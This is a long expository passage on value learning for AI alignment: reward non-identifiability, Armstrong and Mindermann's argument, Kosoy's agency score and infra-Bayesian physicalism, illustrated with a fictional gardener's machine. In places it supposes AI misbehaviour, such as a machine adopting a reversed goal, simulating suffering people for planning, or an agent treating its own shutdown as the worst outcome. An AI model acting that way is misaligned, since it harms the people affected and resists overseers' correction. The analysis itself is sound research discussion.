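An even less informative reward also fits. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that an observer can always use the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes each action as the reward. If Mara covers her tomatoes with newspaper on 90% of cold nights, covering them gets log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and leaving them bare gets log 0.1 ≈ −2.30. These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly, but covering would still get the higher reward if she replaced the tomatoes with a plant that likes frost.

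*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction to warn that a reward can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions about new circumstances. It adds that researchers may be able to identify the reward if they can put people in different environments and watch their behaviour change, and that some important classes of prediction are the same under every reward that fits.

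An observer who knows an agent's goal exactly can still fail to predict its choice, because the agent's past behaviour can also fit more than one set of beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows that treatment A works for 60% of the patients it has seen and treatment B for 40%. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one internal model that fits all the observations, A would work for 80% of these patients and B for 20%. Under another that fits them equally well, A would work for 40% and B for 80%, and an observer can't tell which model the AI has.

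Bellot and colleagues also work out how much an observer can still conclude. In this example, the advantage the AI sees in A over B is at least

P(new level and success, under A) + P(new level and failure, under B) − 1,

where the probabilities come from the old patients. Here that is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation for B over A gives −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if one of these numbers is positive, so the observer can rule out neither. If the new condition never occurred among the old patients, both probabilities are zero and the bound is −1, the lowest value it could have. The mathematics applies to any agent that chooses optimally and understands its familiar surroundings. No upload had ever lived on Mara's street, so by this measure her conduct there rules out nothing about how she would choose among uploads.

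### Preferences and the mistakes that hide them

Mara doesn't choose optimally, which adds a difficulty that more observation can't remove. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into conduct, with all her biases and lapses. The pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her would reveal nothing more. Access to Mara's entire program, which superimitation relies on, would not by itself get around their result.

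Without further assumptions, any reward fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. An AI with no other information can't rule out doing badly, because for every policy it might follow, some reward makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

The usual cure for this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the cure fails, because three useless pairs are among the simplest that fit:

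- Mara wants nothing, and her planner outputs her policy by rote.
- Mara gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- Mara gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Applying a planner to a reward is a simple operation, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. Each of the three pairs is the policy plus a few symbols, so each is close to the minimum length.

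A worse pair comes from reversing both the reward and the planner in the account of Mara that any of her friends would give. In that account, she wants a thriving garden and healthy neighbours and pursues them with ordinary human lapses. Under the reversed reward, she wants dead beans and sick neighbours. The reversed planner does for each reward what the old planner would have done for its opposite. The reversals cancel, so the new pair produces exactly the same behaviour. The reversed account is only a couple of minus signs longer, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the friends' account. But an AI that adopted the reversed account would try to ruin Mara's garden.

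This argument also depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express operations such as reversing a pair in short code, and they acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the right pair has the one-character code "0".

The half of the argument about the right pair is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the friends' account is much longer than the three useless ones, and they point to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to contain such facts for every bias. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational, and people even contradict themselves when someone reorders the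 questions.

All this shows that the right pair is long, but it has to be compared with the shortest program that produces Mara's policy, and that program is long too. The program may itself use her goals and her way of pursuing them, since a brain with goals produced her conduct. If so, the three useless pairs contain the right pair and are slightly longer than it. Nobody knows whether this is true. Either way, the reversed pair is about as short as the right one, so this would not help rule it out.

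People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, and an AI would need some too.

### What a measure of agency excludes

Kosoy, by contrast, thinks behaviour is enough to infer an agent's goal. Her 2023 score is the length of the shortest policy that achieves the goal as well as the agent does, minus the length of the goal. Calculating it doesn't require a description of the agent's biases. The table applies the score to Mara, assuming her starting beliefs are known and again using invented numbers.

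| Goal | Shortest policy that does as well as Mara (bits) | Length of goal (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thriving garden and healthy neighbours | 300 | 5 | 295 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do exactly what Mara does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Do anything but what Mara does | 1 | 1,000 | −999 |
| A ruined garden and sick neighbours | 1 | 7 | −6 |

The reversed goal scores badly because Mara is very bad at achieving it. Staying in bed would ruin the garden faster than what she does, and it takes very few bits to describe. The score therefore removes all of Armstrong and Mindermann's troublesome rewards, including the one that simplicity alone could not remove.

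It does so with its own assumption that people are mostly good at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a modest and plausible one. It fails when people make the same mistake regularly. Suppose Mara waters her beans every evening, and half of them rot. The goal "a thriving garden, healthy neighbours and wet beans" takes 11 bits instead of 5, but Mara wets her beans so reliably that the shortest policy that does as well as she does on this goal takes 310 bits instead of 300. The goal with wet beans therefore scores 299, against 295 for the goal without them, and her machine installs a sprinkler. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, urges researchers who infer goals for AI control to pay particular attention to mistakes, and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one they are learning from.

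The measure may also give a powerful optimiser a low score. A program that searches through every option and takes the best one can be very short, and the score can't much exceed the program's length. Kosoy accepts this and expects a later version to count computing time. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measure by MacDermott and colleagues and related definitions based on behaviour have similar problems, giving odd results in some cases and being impossible to compute in others.

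For the simulated town, even a perfect measure of agency would not settle the question if it were applied only to Mara's past conduct. The bodily goal is short and sensible, Mara pursued it well, and many people would say it is what they meant all along. On her conduct before March, it scores three bits below the plain goal in one language and three bits above it in the other.

### The branch the policy never takes

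Kosoy's 2023 conjecture that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function was about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a reasoner that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and maximises expected utility. It said that if one policy is AIXI's policy for two utility functions U1 and U2, then they are locally equivalent. This means that for any history there is some opening stretch of it after which

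U1 = αU2 + β, with α greater than 0,

for every way the history could continue. The numbers α and β may differ from one stretch to another. Within each stretch the two functions agree about every choice and every gamble, so an AI could use either. Kosoy asked only for local agreement because a small change to a few rewards might never affect what the best policy is.

A reader asked about a game of Go in which some weird position is worth −1.01 instead of −1, which surely wouldn't change the best way to play. Kosoy agreed and gave a simpler counterexample. Let U2 equal U1 everywhere except after some action that the policy never takes, where U2 is 0. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so this change can't raise the value of that action, and the policy is still optimal for both. But U1 may assign different values to the futures that follow that action, while U2 assigns 0 to all of them, so no positive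 α connects the two.

Mara has never opened the tin of slug poison in her shed. Under U1, it matters a good deal whether an open tin kills only slugs or hedgehogs too. Under U2, every future with an open tin is equally worthless. Mara keeps the tin shut under both functions, so either one can be used to predict what she does. But if a child opened the tin, a machine that had to act afterwards would need to know which function was hers, because under U2 it would have no reason to save the hedgehogs.

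The simulated town is a branch of this kind, with even less evidence about its value. Mara could have opened the tin, so leaving it shut shows that she valued opening it no more than leaving it alone. But she could not have built the town, so her behaviour puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on its value to her. A superimitator is meant to do things its user couldn't, so it will spend much of its time in branches where the user's past behaviour gives the least evidence about value.

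Kosoy suggested four ways to repair the conjecture:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, and not on its actions.
- Allow only instrumental reward functions, which depend on what the agent can still bring about from where it stands.
- Claim agreement only along the path that the policy actually takes. Kosoy notes that this might be too weak for superimitation.
- Require the policy to be optimal even in situations it would never bring about. Kosoy doesn't know how to extend this to imperfect agents.

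Another counterexample, posted in reply, works against the observation-only repair. An agent sees either a good signal or a bad one each day, and cares only about k, the number of good days before the first bad one. Let U1 = 1 − 2^(−k) and U2 = 1 − 3^(−k). If one action always makes a good day likelier, always taking it is the best policy for both. But the two functions rank gambles differently. Suppose the agent can choose between one good day for certain and a 60% chance of three good days, otherwise none. An agent with U1 gambles (expected utility 0.525 against 0.5), and an agent with U2 doesn't (0.578 against 0.667). No fixed α makes the functions match, however long the run of good days so far. The policy is so simple that it has hardly any agency by Kosoy's score, and nobody has yet found a case with a highly agentic policy.

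The last of the four repairs comes closest to what Mara's machine needs. It would use what she would do if someone else opened the tin.

### If Mara met an upload

Superimitation has access to that information in principle, because it works from Mara's program and not just the record of her past. This is the best reply to the difficulty, since one of the two goals, plain or bodily, may fit her program better even though both fit her past equally.

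Suppose the man at number four has become an upload and speaks to Mara from a screen. His server is about to lose power, and she has one generator, which she can connect either to his server or to the heat lamps over her seedlings. Suppose also that Mara as she was in March would calmly choose the seedlings, here and in similar situations. This choice is a serious mistake on the plain goal but sensible on the bodily goal. If 1 random policy in 256 does as well as hers on the plain goal, and 1 in 1,024 on the bodily goal, the difference favours the bodily goal by two bits. That cuts the odds against it from 8 to 1 down to 2 to 1. The upload plan now has an expected score of 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 8 = 16, which is below the ordinary plan's 17 even in the language that favoured the upload plan.

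This reply uses the experimenters' remedy without running the experiment. If agents choose optimally, watching them in every possible environment resolves the ambiguity that remains after watching them in only one. The reply works when Mara would understand the situation, the two goals would lead to different actions, and she would respond the same way if the scene were described differently.

The scoring has a weakness, because Kosoy's 2023 measure relies on the agent's own starting beliefs. If Mara in March thought she had a one-in-a-million chance of ever meeting an upload, then a 12-point mistake about uploads lowers her expected score by 0.000012. A rival policy could get every upload wrong and make up the loss by covering the tomatoes a little more reliably. The program contains the evidence, but it would have almost no effect on a measure that weights situations by how likely Mara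 thought they were. Giving unlikely situations more weight would fix this, but somebody would have to decide how much more.

Her response may also be a reaction to strangeness rather than a judgement. Suppose the man from number four first speaks to her out of the kettle, and she screams and pulls out the plug. This counts in favour of the bodily goal, under which nobody died, but she would have done the same to any kettle that talked. One could test this by running her program on something just as strange that neither goal cares about, such as a kettle that recites the shipping forecast. If she unplugs that too, she was reacting to the strangeness, and her response gives no reason to prefer either goal.

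With stranger inputs, even this control fails. She might see a town of uploads only as columns of server readings, and she would do nothing because she wouldn't know there was anything to do. The plain goal and the bodily goal would then fit her program equally well, just as they fit her past.

Mara's first response may also be only an early step in making up her mind. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that software agents should help users make up their minds rather than only question them. Mara's program also determines what she would conclude after a year of chatting with an uploaded friend, and what she would conclude after a year of reading horror stories about servers. The two conclusions may differ.

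Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even when a response is calm, consistent and well-informed. If Mara always saves the seedlings, she may not count uploads as neighbours, or she may count them but have a prejudice against people without faces that she would be ashamed of. Her entire program is consistent with both explanations.

### Adding the missing assumption

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour and simplicity are not enough, and tries to supply the missing assumption from data. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and learning from these examples how to infer rewards from behaviour. Mara's machine could study people growing beans for a cash prize. If they overwater when only healthy beans can win, overwatering is a mistake, and the machine can drop the sprinkler. This is an advance on the problem of regular mistakes,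 but it helps less with uploads, since somebody would first have to know the right reward in a case that involves them.

Another response is to keep all the goals that fit and choose the option whose lowest score under any of them is highest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and give an algorithm for comparing two policies this way, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs. For Mara, the upload plan has a worst-case score of 8 and the ordinary plan has 17, so the machine leaves the neighbours alone, whichever programming language is used. The answer depends on which goals are in the set. If the set includes the reversed goal, the best option for a thriving garden is the worst one for a ruined garden, and the machine may find no plan worth choosing. Somebody has to exclude that goal for a reason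 that Mara's behaviour doesn't provide.

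## Values over computations, with the AI as one of them

All the goals compared so far mention neighbours, gardens and bodies, but Mara's machine may not share her vocabulary. If its best physics has no term for "neighbour", the machine can't pursue a goal about neighbours, however well that goal fits Mara's program. Superimitation is meant to avoid this problem by stating every agent's values in the same terms: which programs the universe runs and what results they have. It takes these terms from infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed formal computational realism. Mara's machine is also a program, so it falls within the domain of her utility function, but the theory doesn't determine what value the function assigns it.

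### Universes as lists of results

Suppose two programs each return 0 or 1. Program A is the machine's decision about the man at number four. It returns 1 if the machine presses him to see a doctor and 0 if it leaves him alone. Program P is a detailed simulation of the man in a kitchen that exists only in the simulation. It returns 1 if he goes to the doctor unprompted and 0 if he stays at home.

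A computational universe is a complete list of results, one for each program. Here there are four possible lists, and together they make up the set Γ:

Γ = {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)},

with A's result first and P's second. Only one list is correct, just as only one answer to 7 × 9 is correct, but an agent may not know which. (Some programs never finish. The theory gives them a made-up result, which does no harm because no event could contradict it.)

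The physical world may carry information about which list is correct. The subset of Γ containing every list compatible with the whole of physical history represents this information. The universe runs a program if every list in the subset gives the same result for that program.

| Subset of Γ | What the universe runs |
|---|---|
| {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)} | Neither program |
| {(0,0), (0,1)} | Only A, which returns 0: the machine leaves the man alone without simulating him |
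| {(0,1)} | Both: the simulated man goes to the doctor, and the machine leaves the real one alone |
| {(0,0), (1,1)} | Neither, although the world carries the information that their results match |

The last row shows that the world can contain partial information about a program without running it. Suppose a richer simulation of the man could end with him going to the doctor, phoning the surgery, sulking or shouting. If a rough model rules out sulking and shouting, two outcomes remain possible, so the universe has not run the full simulation. Mara does much the same when she imagines talking to him. This sharply distinguishes a rough model of a person from a detailed one, which her own ideas about gossip and prying did not do.

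A utility function in this theory takes two inputs, the correct list and a subset that contains it. With two yes/no programs there are 32 such pairs, because each of the four lists belongs to eight subsets. These pairs stay the same if the machine's theory of physics changes from atoms to quantum fields, or to something nobody has thought of yet. De Blanc's ontological crisis therefore doesn't arise for values that an agent can state in terms of programs.

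The pairs also don't mention anybody's senses or limbs, so nobody has to map the machine's actions to Mara's and decide for her which of her actions corresponds to the machine copying itself. Because Mara and the machine share a domain, they have the same values if they give the same numbers to the same pairs.

### The bridge transform

The machine still has to get from a description of physics to a subset of Γ. Each of its hypotheses is a joint belief about computational universes and physical ones, and a calculation called the bridge transform extends this to a belief about which programs run. The transform uses the same test that superimitation uses to find programs, which is whether the physical world would look different if the program's result were different. Kosoy told Filan in a 2022 podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the answer can be a matter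 of degree. If the world where a program returns 0 would have nothing in common with the world where it returns 1, the universe runs the program. If the two worlds overlap, the size of the overlap gives a probability.

Suppose a lamp in Mara's hall glows green with probability 0.9 if P returns 1 and 0.2 if P returns 0, and otherwise glows red. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 on green and 0.1 on red, so the probability that the universe isn't running P is at most 0.3.

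The comparison works only if the machine's beliefs leave both results open. If the machine were certain of P's result from the start, it would have nothing to compare, and the test would count P as running regardless of what the lamp did. The theory therefore uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the machine can leave a result open without assigning it a probability. The machine then judges each plan by the distribution in the set under which that plan does worst. The term "infra-Bayesian" in the theory's old name refers to this approach.

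The machine uses the same test to locate itself. A hypothesis predicts that the machine will see Mara's kitchen if, under that hypothesis, the world would be different depending on how the machine's program responded to seeing the kitchen. The machine can more or less ignore any hypothesis under which its program doesn't run anywhere, since nothing it does would matter there.

### Which program is a healthy neighbour?

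In this theory, wanting something means wanting the universe to run certain programs with certain results. Kosoy and Appel discuss an agent that wants diamonds. Its designer picks a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and the agent then wants the universe to run the computations that make up that physics, with plenty of diamond in them. A chemist's definition of diamond and a quantum physicist's might pick out the same things in our universe but different things in another. Kosoy and Appel treat the choice as a matter of definition, with no single right answer. They suspect that human values work similarly, with a theory of people implicit in the brain serving the same role as the diamond agent's theory of physics.

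In Mara's case, something has to determine which program represents a healthy neighbour. It could be a mind alone, or a mind with a body computed cell by cell. The plain goal is compatible with the first, but the bodily goal needs the second. The old question about uploads therefore becomes a question about which program to look for.

The domain does rule out some answers. Kosoy accepts that an agent of this kind does not distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan tested this with two worlds, a quantum one that contains a simulation of a classical world and a classical one that contains a simulation of a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that the agent's preferences could hardly distinguish the two, because it cares about which computations run and not what they run on.

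Mara can therefore hold the bodily goal only in a weak form. If the simulated town included its residents' lungs and livers in enough detail, the residents would have living bodies by any standard the theory can express. If she objected that those lungs were only electricity in a server, her preference would fall outside the domain and the machine would ignore it. Kosoy allows that people may find this view objectionable, or liberating because it removes puzzles about what separates a simulation from the real thing. Either way, the designers have answered Mara's question for her, and their answer favours the upload plan.

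*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) disputes the premise, arguing that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process and that an AI can simulate consciousness without being conscious. If he is right, a machine built on the theory described here could create simulated neighbours who feel nothing and score them as it would score real ones. The bridge transform would not prevent this, because it tests whether a program runs, not whether running it involves any experience.

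### The number Mara never gave

Neither A nor P had run before March. In the toy case, Mara's life up to the cut-off involved only the four pairs whose subset is the whole of Γ. Her utility function must also assign numbers to the other 28 pairs.

One of those numbers can determine what the machine does. Suppose Mara assigns a value of 10 to the man seeing a doctor unprompted, 8 to his going after the machine presses him, and 0 to his staying at home. Pressing always works, and he has a 70% chance of going unprompted. The sums below use ordinary probabilities because the worst-case rule would make them longer without changing the point. Leaving him alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and pressing him is worth 8.

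The machine could also run the simulation first. If it predicts the man perfectly, the machine can leave him alone when he would go unprompted and press him when he wouldn't, for an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

The simulation improves the plan by 1.4. The simulated man may be frightened about his health, and the machine will delete him by lunchtime. Let d be how much worse a world is, by Mara's values, for containing him. The machine should run the simulation if d is less than 1.4 and should not if d is more, but Mara never had a reason to decide what d is.

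If a machine's values were about visible objects on the street, it might be impossible to state this question in terms of them. Here the utility function's domain includes what is needed to state the question exactly, but the value of d is missing. The machine has to infer d from Mara's program, and such inferences are ambiguous.

Mara's values can be partly about the machine's own decision without circularity, because the values 10, 8 and 0 stay fixed while the machine supposes first that A returns 0 and then that it returns 1. Mara does the same when she compares two holidays that both include her. As Kosoy described it to Filan, the machine goes through its possible policies. For each one, it keeps only the possibilities in which its program's results match the policy, and works out how good they are overall.

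Somebody could take a machine that relies on consent and run its program with a false memory of Mara saying yes. If the machine had to plan for faked runs as well as real ones, it could never trust its memory, so it could never learn anything. It therefore takes responsibility, as Kosoy puts it, only for what it does after a history whose earlier steps all really ran. It treats whatever a faked run does as an outside event.

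### A user who cares how the machine decides

Suppose Mara's values in March include a rule that the machine must not act on her wishes without asking. A utility function can easily express the simplest version of this rule. The input to the machine's program is a history of what the machine has done and seen, so the function can assign lower utility to every history in which the machine digs before it asks.

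The rule is more awkward when it applies to itself. Mara never told the machine about the rule. The machine inferred it from her program, so when it asks before digging, it is acting on a wish it hasn't asked about. This is harmless if the rule covers only wishes about the garden and the neighbours, but if it covers every wish, the machine can't follow the rule without also breaking it.

The choice is still well defined. Suppose three new flower beds are worth 12 to Mara and each unasked act subtracts 5. Digging all three without a word scores 12 − 15 = −3, and doing nothing scores 0. Asking once, getting a yes and then digging scores 12 if the rule is narrow and 12 − 5 = 7 if it covers every wish. The machine asks in both cases. A machine that accepted only policies without violations could not choose under a rule that every policy breaks, but this machine compares scores.

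Mara may mind the digging less than a machine that works out what she wants without her knowledge. This preference is harder to express because the theory identifies a program by its results. Two machines that always give the same answers count as the same program, even if one reaches them by studying Mara and the other by luck. The utility function can depend on what happens inside the machine only by referring to other programs that run along the way.

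Suppose program W returns "yes" or "no" according to whether Mara would have signed the neighbours up in March if a visitor had explained the simulated town over tea and asked her to. W works this out by simulating Mara during that visit, which never happened, for as long as she takes to decide. Her utility function can assign lower utility to a universe that runs W. According to a theorem in the theory's latest version, if a universe runs one program exactly when a second, yes/no program returns "yes", then it also runs the second. So if the machine starts the town exactly when W returns "yes", the universe has run W.

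This is a serious problem for superimitation, which fills gaps by using what Mara's program would have done in situations she never met. Computing her exact response to such a situation creates a Mara who is in it. The machine may therefore have to simulate Mara to find out how much she minds people being simulated, which is a practical circularity rather than a logical one.

The AI can partly escape this problem by using a rough model of her, which leaves more than one response open and so doesn't count as running her. But it then has to act on a guess about her values where they are hardest to guess. The theory's developers have noticed a related problem. An agent that avoids running people too strictly may be unable to learn. They suggest that the agent could ignore the danger for simulations on one trusted computer. That may be sensible engineering, but it would be the designers who decided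 that simulated people on that computer don't count.

### When running more programs could never be bad

The original form of the theory would have answered the question about d by itself. It included a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make an outcome worse if the results of all programs stay the same. Running P as well as A shrinks the subset from {(0,0), (0,1)} to {(0,1)}. Under the principle, utility cannot fall when that happens, so d could not be more than zero.

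This requirement followed from the original bridge transform and wasn't something Kosoy and Appel set out to impose. The transform could establish that a program was running but never that it wasn't, because any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one, with more programs running in the detail. Kosoy told Filan that, for all such an agent knows, things smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people. The agent also judges plans by the worst case, and if it dislikes a program, the worst case is always that the program runs, whatever the agent does.

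If an agent dislikes a program in spite of the principle, the original theory in effect gives a world without the program the lower of its actual utility and the utility it would have with the program. For Mara's machine, leaving the man alone is then worth 7 − d, pressing him 8 − d, and simulating him first 9.4 − d. The penalty d applies to every option, so it cancels out, and the machine runs the simulation however much Mara would have hated it.

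People's values don't obey this principle. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy man enjoying his life and the other a person who wishes he had never existed. Most of us would want the universe to run the first and not the second, but the principle rules out that preference. It also makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. Under the principle, an agent that cares only about its own experiences considers death the worst outcome and never considers another copy of itself bad. That would be a problem in a machine that someone might need to switch off.

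Kosoy and Appel offered several explanations without claiming to be sure of any. Perhaps people are not the kind of agent the theory describes, or the theory was wrong. Perhaps nobody can rule out an afterlife, so someone who prefers death to a terrible life is betting on what comes next. Or perhaps people should accept the principle, strange as it is.

They also argued that an AI with this flaw might do little harm in practice. If it had to choose between the end of everything and something even worse, things would already have gone badly wrong. They thought it would seldom have a reason to create extra worlds with terrible things in them, but noted an exception for an AI with several users. It might build Alice a private world that she loves and in which terrible things happen to Bob, and count this as a good compromise. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also tentatively suggests that superimitation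 would have no strong incentive to run the computations its user dislikes. The example of the man at number four makes this less reassuring, because detailed simulations of people are useful for planning, and a machine that can't count their suffering has an ordinary reason to run them.

In 2025, a new version of the theory removed the principle. This version still rejects any hypothesis that confidently predicts a program's result without the universe running the program. It replaces the bridge transform with a conservative one, which treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason it must. The machine can now believe that P isn't running, so its worst case no longer always includes P. With d at 5, the options are worth 7, 8 and 4.4 (9.4 − 5), and the machine presses the man without simulating him.

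A drawback of the change is that an agent that learns more can now restore possibilities it had excluded, whereas under the old transform it could only rule possibilities out. For example, with a single program and an agent that knows nothing about how programs and physics are connected, the old transform leaves open whether the program runs, while the new one implies that it doesn't. If the agent then becomes certain of the program's result, the new transform implies that the program does run. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair but set it aside because they expected this behaviour to interfere with learning.

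Kosoy now calls the solution seemingly satisfactory. She adds that part of the old principle survives as a limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not. Mara's machine can now respect a wish for nobody to simulate her neighbours, but it can never be sure that nobody is doing it. The theory still has no guarantees about how well its agents learn, which its developers consider its biggest remaining gap.

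### Does Mara see the world from inside or outside?

The shared domain helps only if Mara's values are defined over it, and they may instead be about her own actions and observations. Kosoy calls an agent Cartesian if it describes the world from its own point of view, with a sharp boundary between itself and everything else, and physicalist if it treats itself as part of the universe.

The difference affects beliefs as well as values. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian robot can take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels black" is a very short description in the only terms it has. A physicalist robot would find the same idea very contrived, because it sees the camera as a complicated object with no special role in physics.

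*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three ways to combine a user of one kind with an AI of one kind.

**Physicalist user, physicalist AI.** In this option, Mara's values are already about which programs run, so the AI doesn't need to translate them. In 2023, anyone who took this option had to explain why people's considered values would obey the monotonicity principle, but according to a later edit, that no longer seems necessary. The option also helps with beliefs. Two Cartesian agents can start with beliefs that look identical when written down and still disagree later, because each agent's beliefs are about its own observations. For example, if Alice is much more influential than Bob, she has more reason to suspect that somebody is simulating her. Physicalist agents in the same universe should have no such reason to diverge. The option is weakest in assuming that Mara is a physicalist.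 Kosoy and Appel remark that people took many centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special, and that nothing in our evolution required us to stop.

**Cartesian user, "transcartesian" AI.** The AI gives the special position to Mara instead of itself and describes the universe from her point of view. It can then use her utility function unchanged. In 2023 Kosoy had only an early sketch of how to formalise this. The option would give up the shared domain, and with it the guarantee that the domain includes the AI. Mara's values would cover the AI only as something that might appear in her life.

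When the user is Cartesian and the AI is physicalist, somebody has to translate Mara's values into values about programs. Kosoy and Appel give a method for a user who cares only about her own experiences. The AI finds all the histories in which the universe runs the user's program, assumes the worst about how each one continues, and takes the highest of these worst-case values.

The recipe gives the expected answer while there is only one Mara. Suppose the universe runs her on two complete histories, one in which she spends the summer in her garden, worth 8, and one in which she spends it in a hospital bed, worth 3. The recipe gives 8 and ignores the Mara in hospital. The monotonicity principle required this, because under it a second Mara could not make things worse. Without the principle, a translator could just as well use the value of the worse-off Mara, 3, or the average of the two,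 5.5. All three rules agree about every situation Mara was in before March, so her past gives no basis for choosing among them. The new theory therefore no longer requires the implausible answer of 8, but it leaves the choice of rule to whoever writes the translation.

A longer recipe handles values about things the user doesn't observe, such as the health of the family at number nine. It treats Mara's picture of the street as a program that takes today's state, her action and whatever nature does, and returns tomorrow's state. A history counts only if the universe runs both Mara and this program along it. The recipe assumes someone has already made Mara's picture of the street exact. Whether the simulated town also runs her picture depends on how detailed it is and on which states of the town correspond to which states of the street.

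### What counts as running, and how many times

A critic of PreDCA argued that the bridge transform finds programs whose results the universe contains information about, which can differ from the programs that the universe runs. For example, one program might search a formal system for a contradiction while another tries to show that the system has none. If either succeeds, the other must fail. A universe that runs only the first program would have to look different if the second had a different result, so the bridge transform counts both as running.

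This would be alarming if the program that didn't run were a person. In the critic's example, one program does a piece of mathematics. A second program simulates a room where somebody gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and returns whether the person screams. You can infer the second program's result from the first's, which raises the question of whether a universe that only does the mathematics contains a person in pain.

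Kosoy replied that it doesn't. A person in a room produces many results besides the scream, including everything she does while she waits. A universe that only does the mathematics contains no information about those other results, so the bridge transform doesn't place a person there. The critic accepted this answer.

The reply works because people are complicated. A serious definition of the simulated man has to include so many of his responses that nobody could know them all without in effect running him. The reply fails in the toy case, where the man is a single bit and a machine that deduced the bit by some shortcut would count as having run him. By the same reasoning, if a machine did know all of a complicated man's responses, the theory would count him as running, even if the machine held them in a form that looked nothing like a mind.

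A related question is whether two agents must agree on which programs are running. If a hypothesis asserts a fact about a program's result, the bridge transform treats the universe as containing that fact, so whether the program runs might seem to depend on what a particular agent knows. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that an agent is part of the universe, so once it knows the fact, the universe does contain it, and any other agent should agree. They have not proved this. The question matters for alignment because Mara and her machine can share a utility function and still favor different actions if they disagree about which people are running.

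The critic also objected that the theory can represent whether the universe runs a program on a given history, but not how many copies it runs. Most people think the number of copies matters, so the values an AI infers from them may conflict with the framework it has to express them in. Kosoy argued to Filan that the number of copies isn't a real quantity, because no clear line separates two copies from one sturdy copy. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do side by side. But a single computer may calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or may have thicker wires than another.

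The critic granted that she has valid philosophical arguments, but this doesn't help a user who disagrees with them. The theory counts Mara's twelve neighbours separately because they are twelve different programs. If the simulated town ran on two identical servers, the second would add nothing under the theory, which seems right. But if a simulated man suffered in exactly the same way on a thousand servers, the theory would count his suffering only once, and Mara might well object.

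The same rule applies to the machine. Copies of it that tend different gardens soon have different histories and count separately, so Mara's values can treat each one as welcome or not. A thousand copies with the same history count as one. The machine can take into account any dislike she would have of the electricity they use or the heat they give off, because those effects change what else the universe runs, but the domain can't represent a dislike of their number alone.

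## Carrying values into a larger set of possibilities

Stating every value in terms of programs lets Mara's machine describe any new possibility, but doesn't tell it what value to give that possibility. Her old values may still limit what the new ones can be. If she would rather lose a bean plant than see a neighbour fall ill, learning that people can become uploads seems to give her no reason to change her mind. De Blanc and several economists and philosophers have tried to work out what should stay the same when the list of possible states grows, and how far that determines the values of the new states.

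### Translating between two models

To resolve an ontological crisis, de Blanc translates the old utility function into the new ontology. He treats both ontologies as models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the probability of each next state depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets an observation, whose probability depends on the new state.

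The translation is a map φ from each state of the new model to probabilities over the states of the old one. A new state s gets the average

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t),

where t runs over the old states. If s maps to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, its utility is 7.

De Blanc picks the map that best lets each model substitute for the other. To test this, he adds a second map from old states to new ones. He translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He runs the same test in the other direction, and a similar one on the observations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as one becomes a worse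 approximation of the other. He then chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

De Blanc tried this on a robot that believes its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The robot can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and different starting maps led to different final maps. In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end maps to the old one and keeps its utility of 1, and every other square gets 0. The new middle square maps about equally to the two old middle squares, so if those had had utilities of 1 and 2, it would have had a utility of about 1.5.

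De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds for the old corridor, but the new middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time, because the translation has to map five squares onto four.

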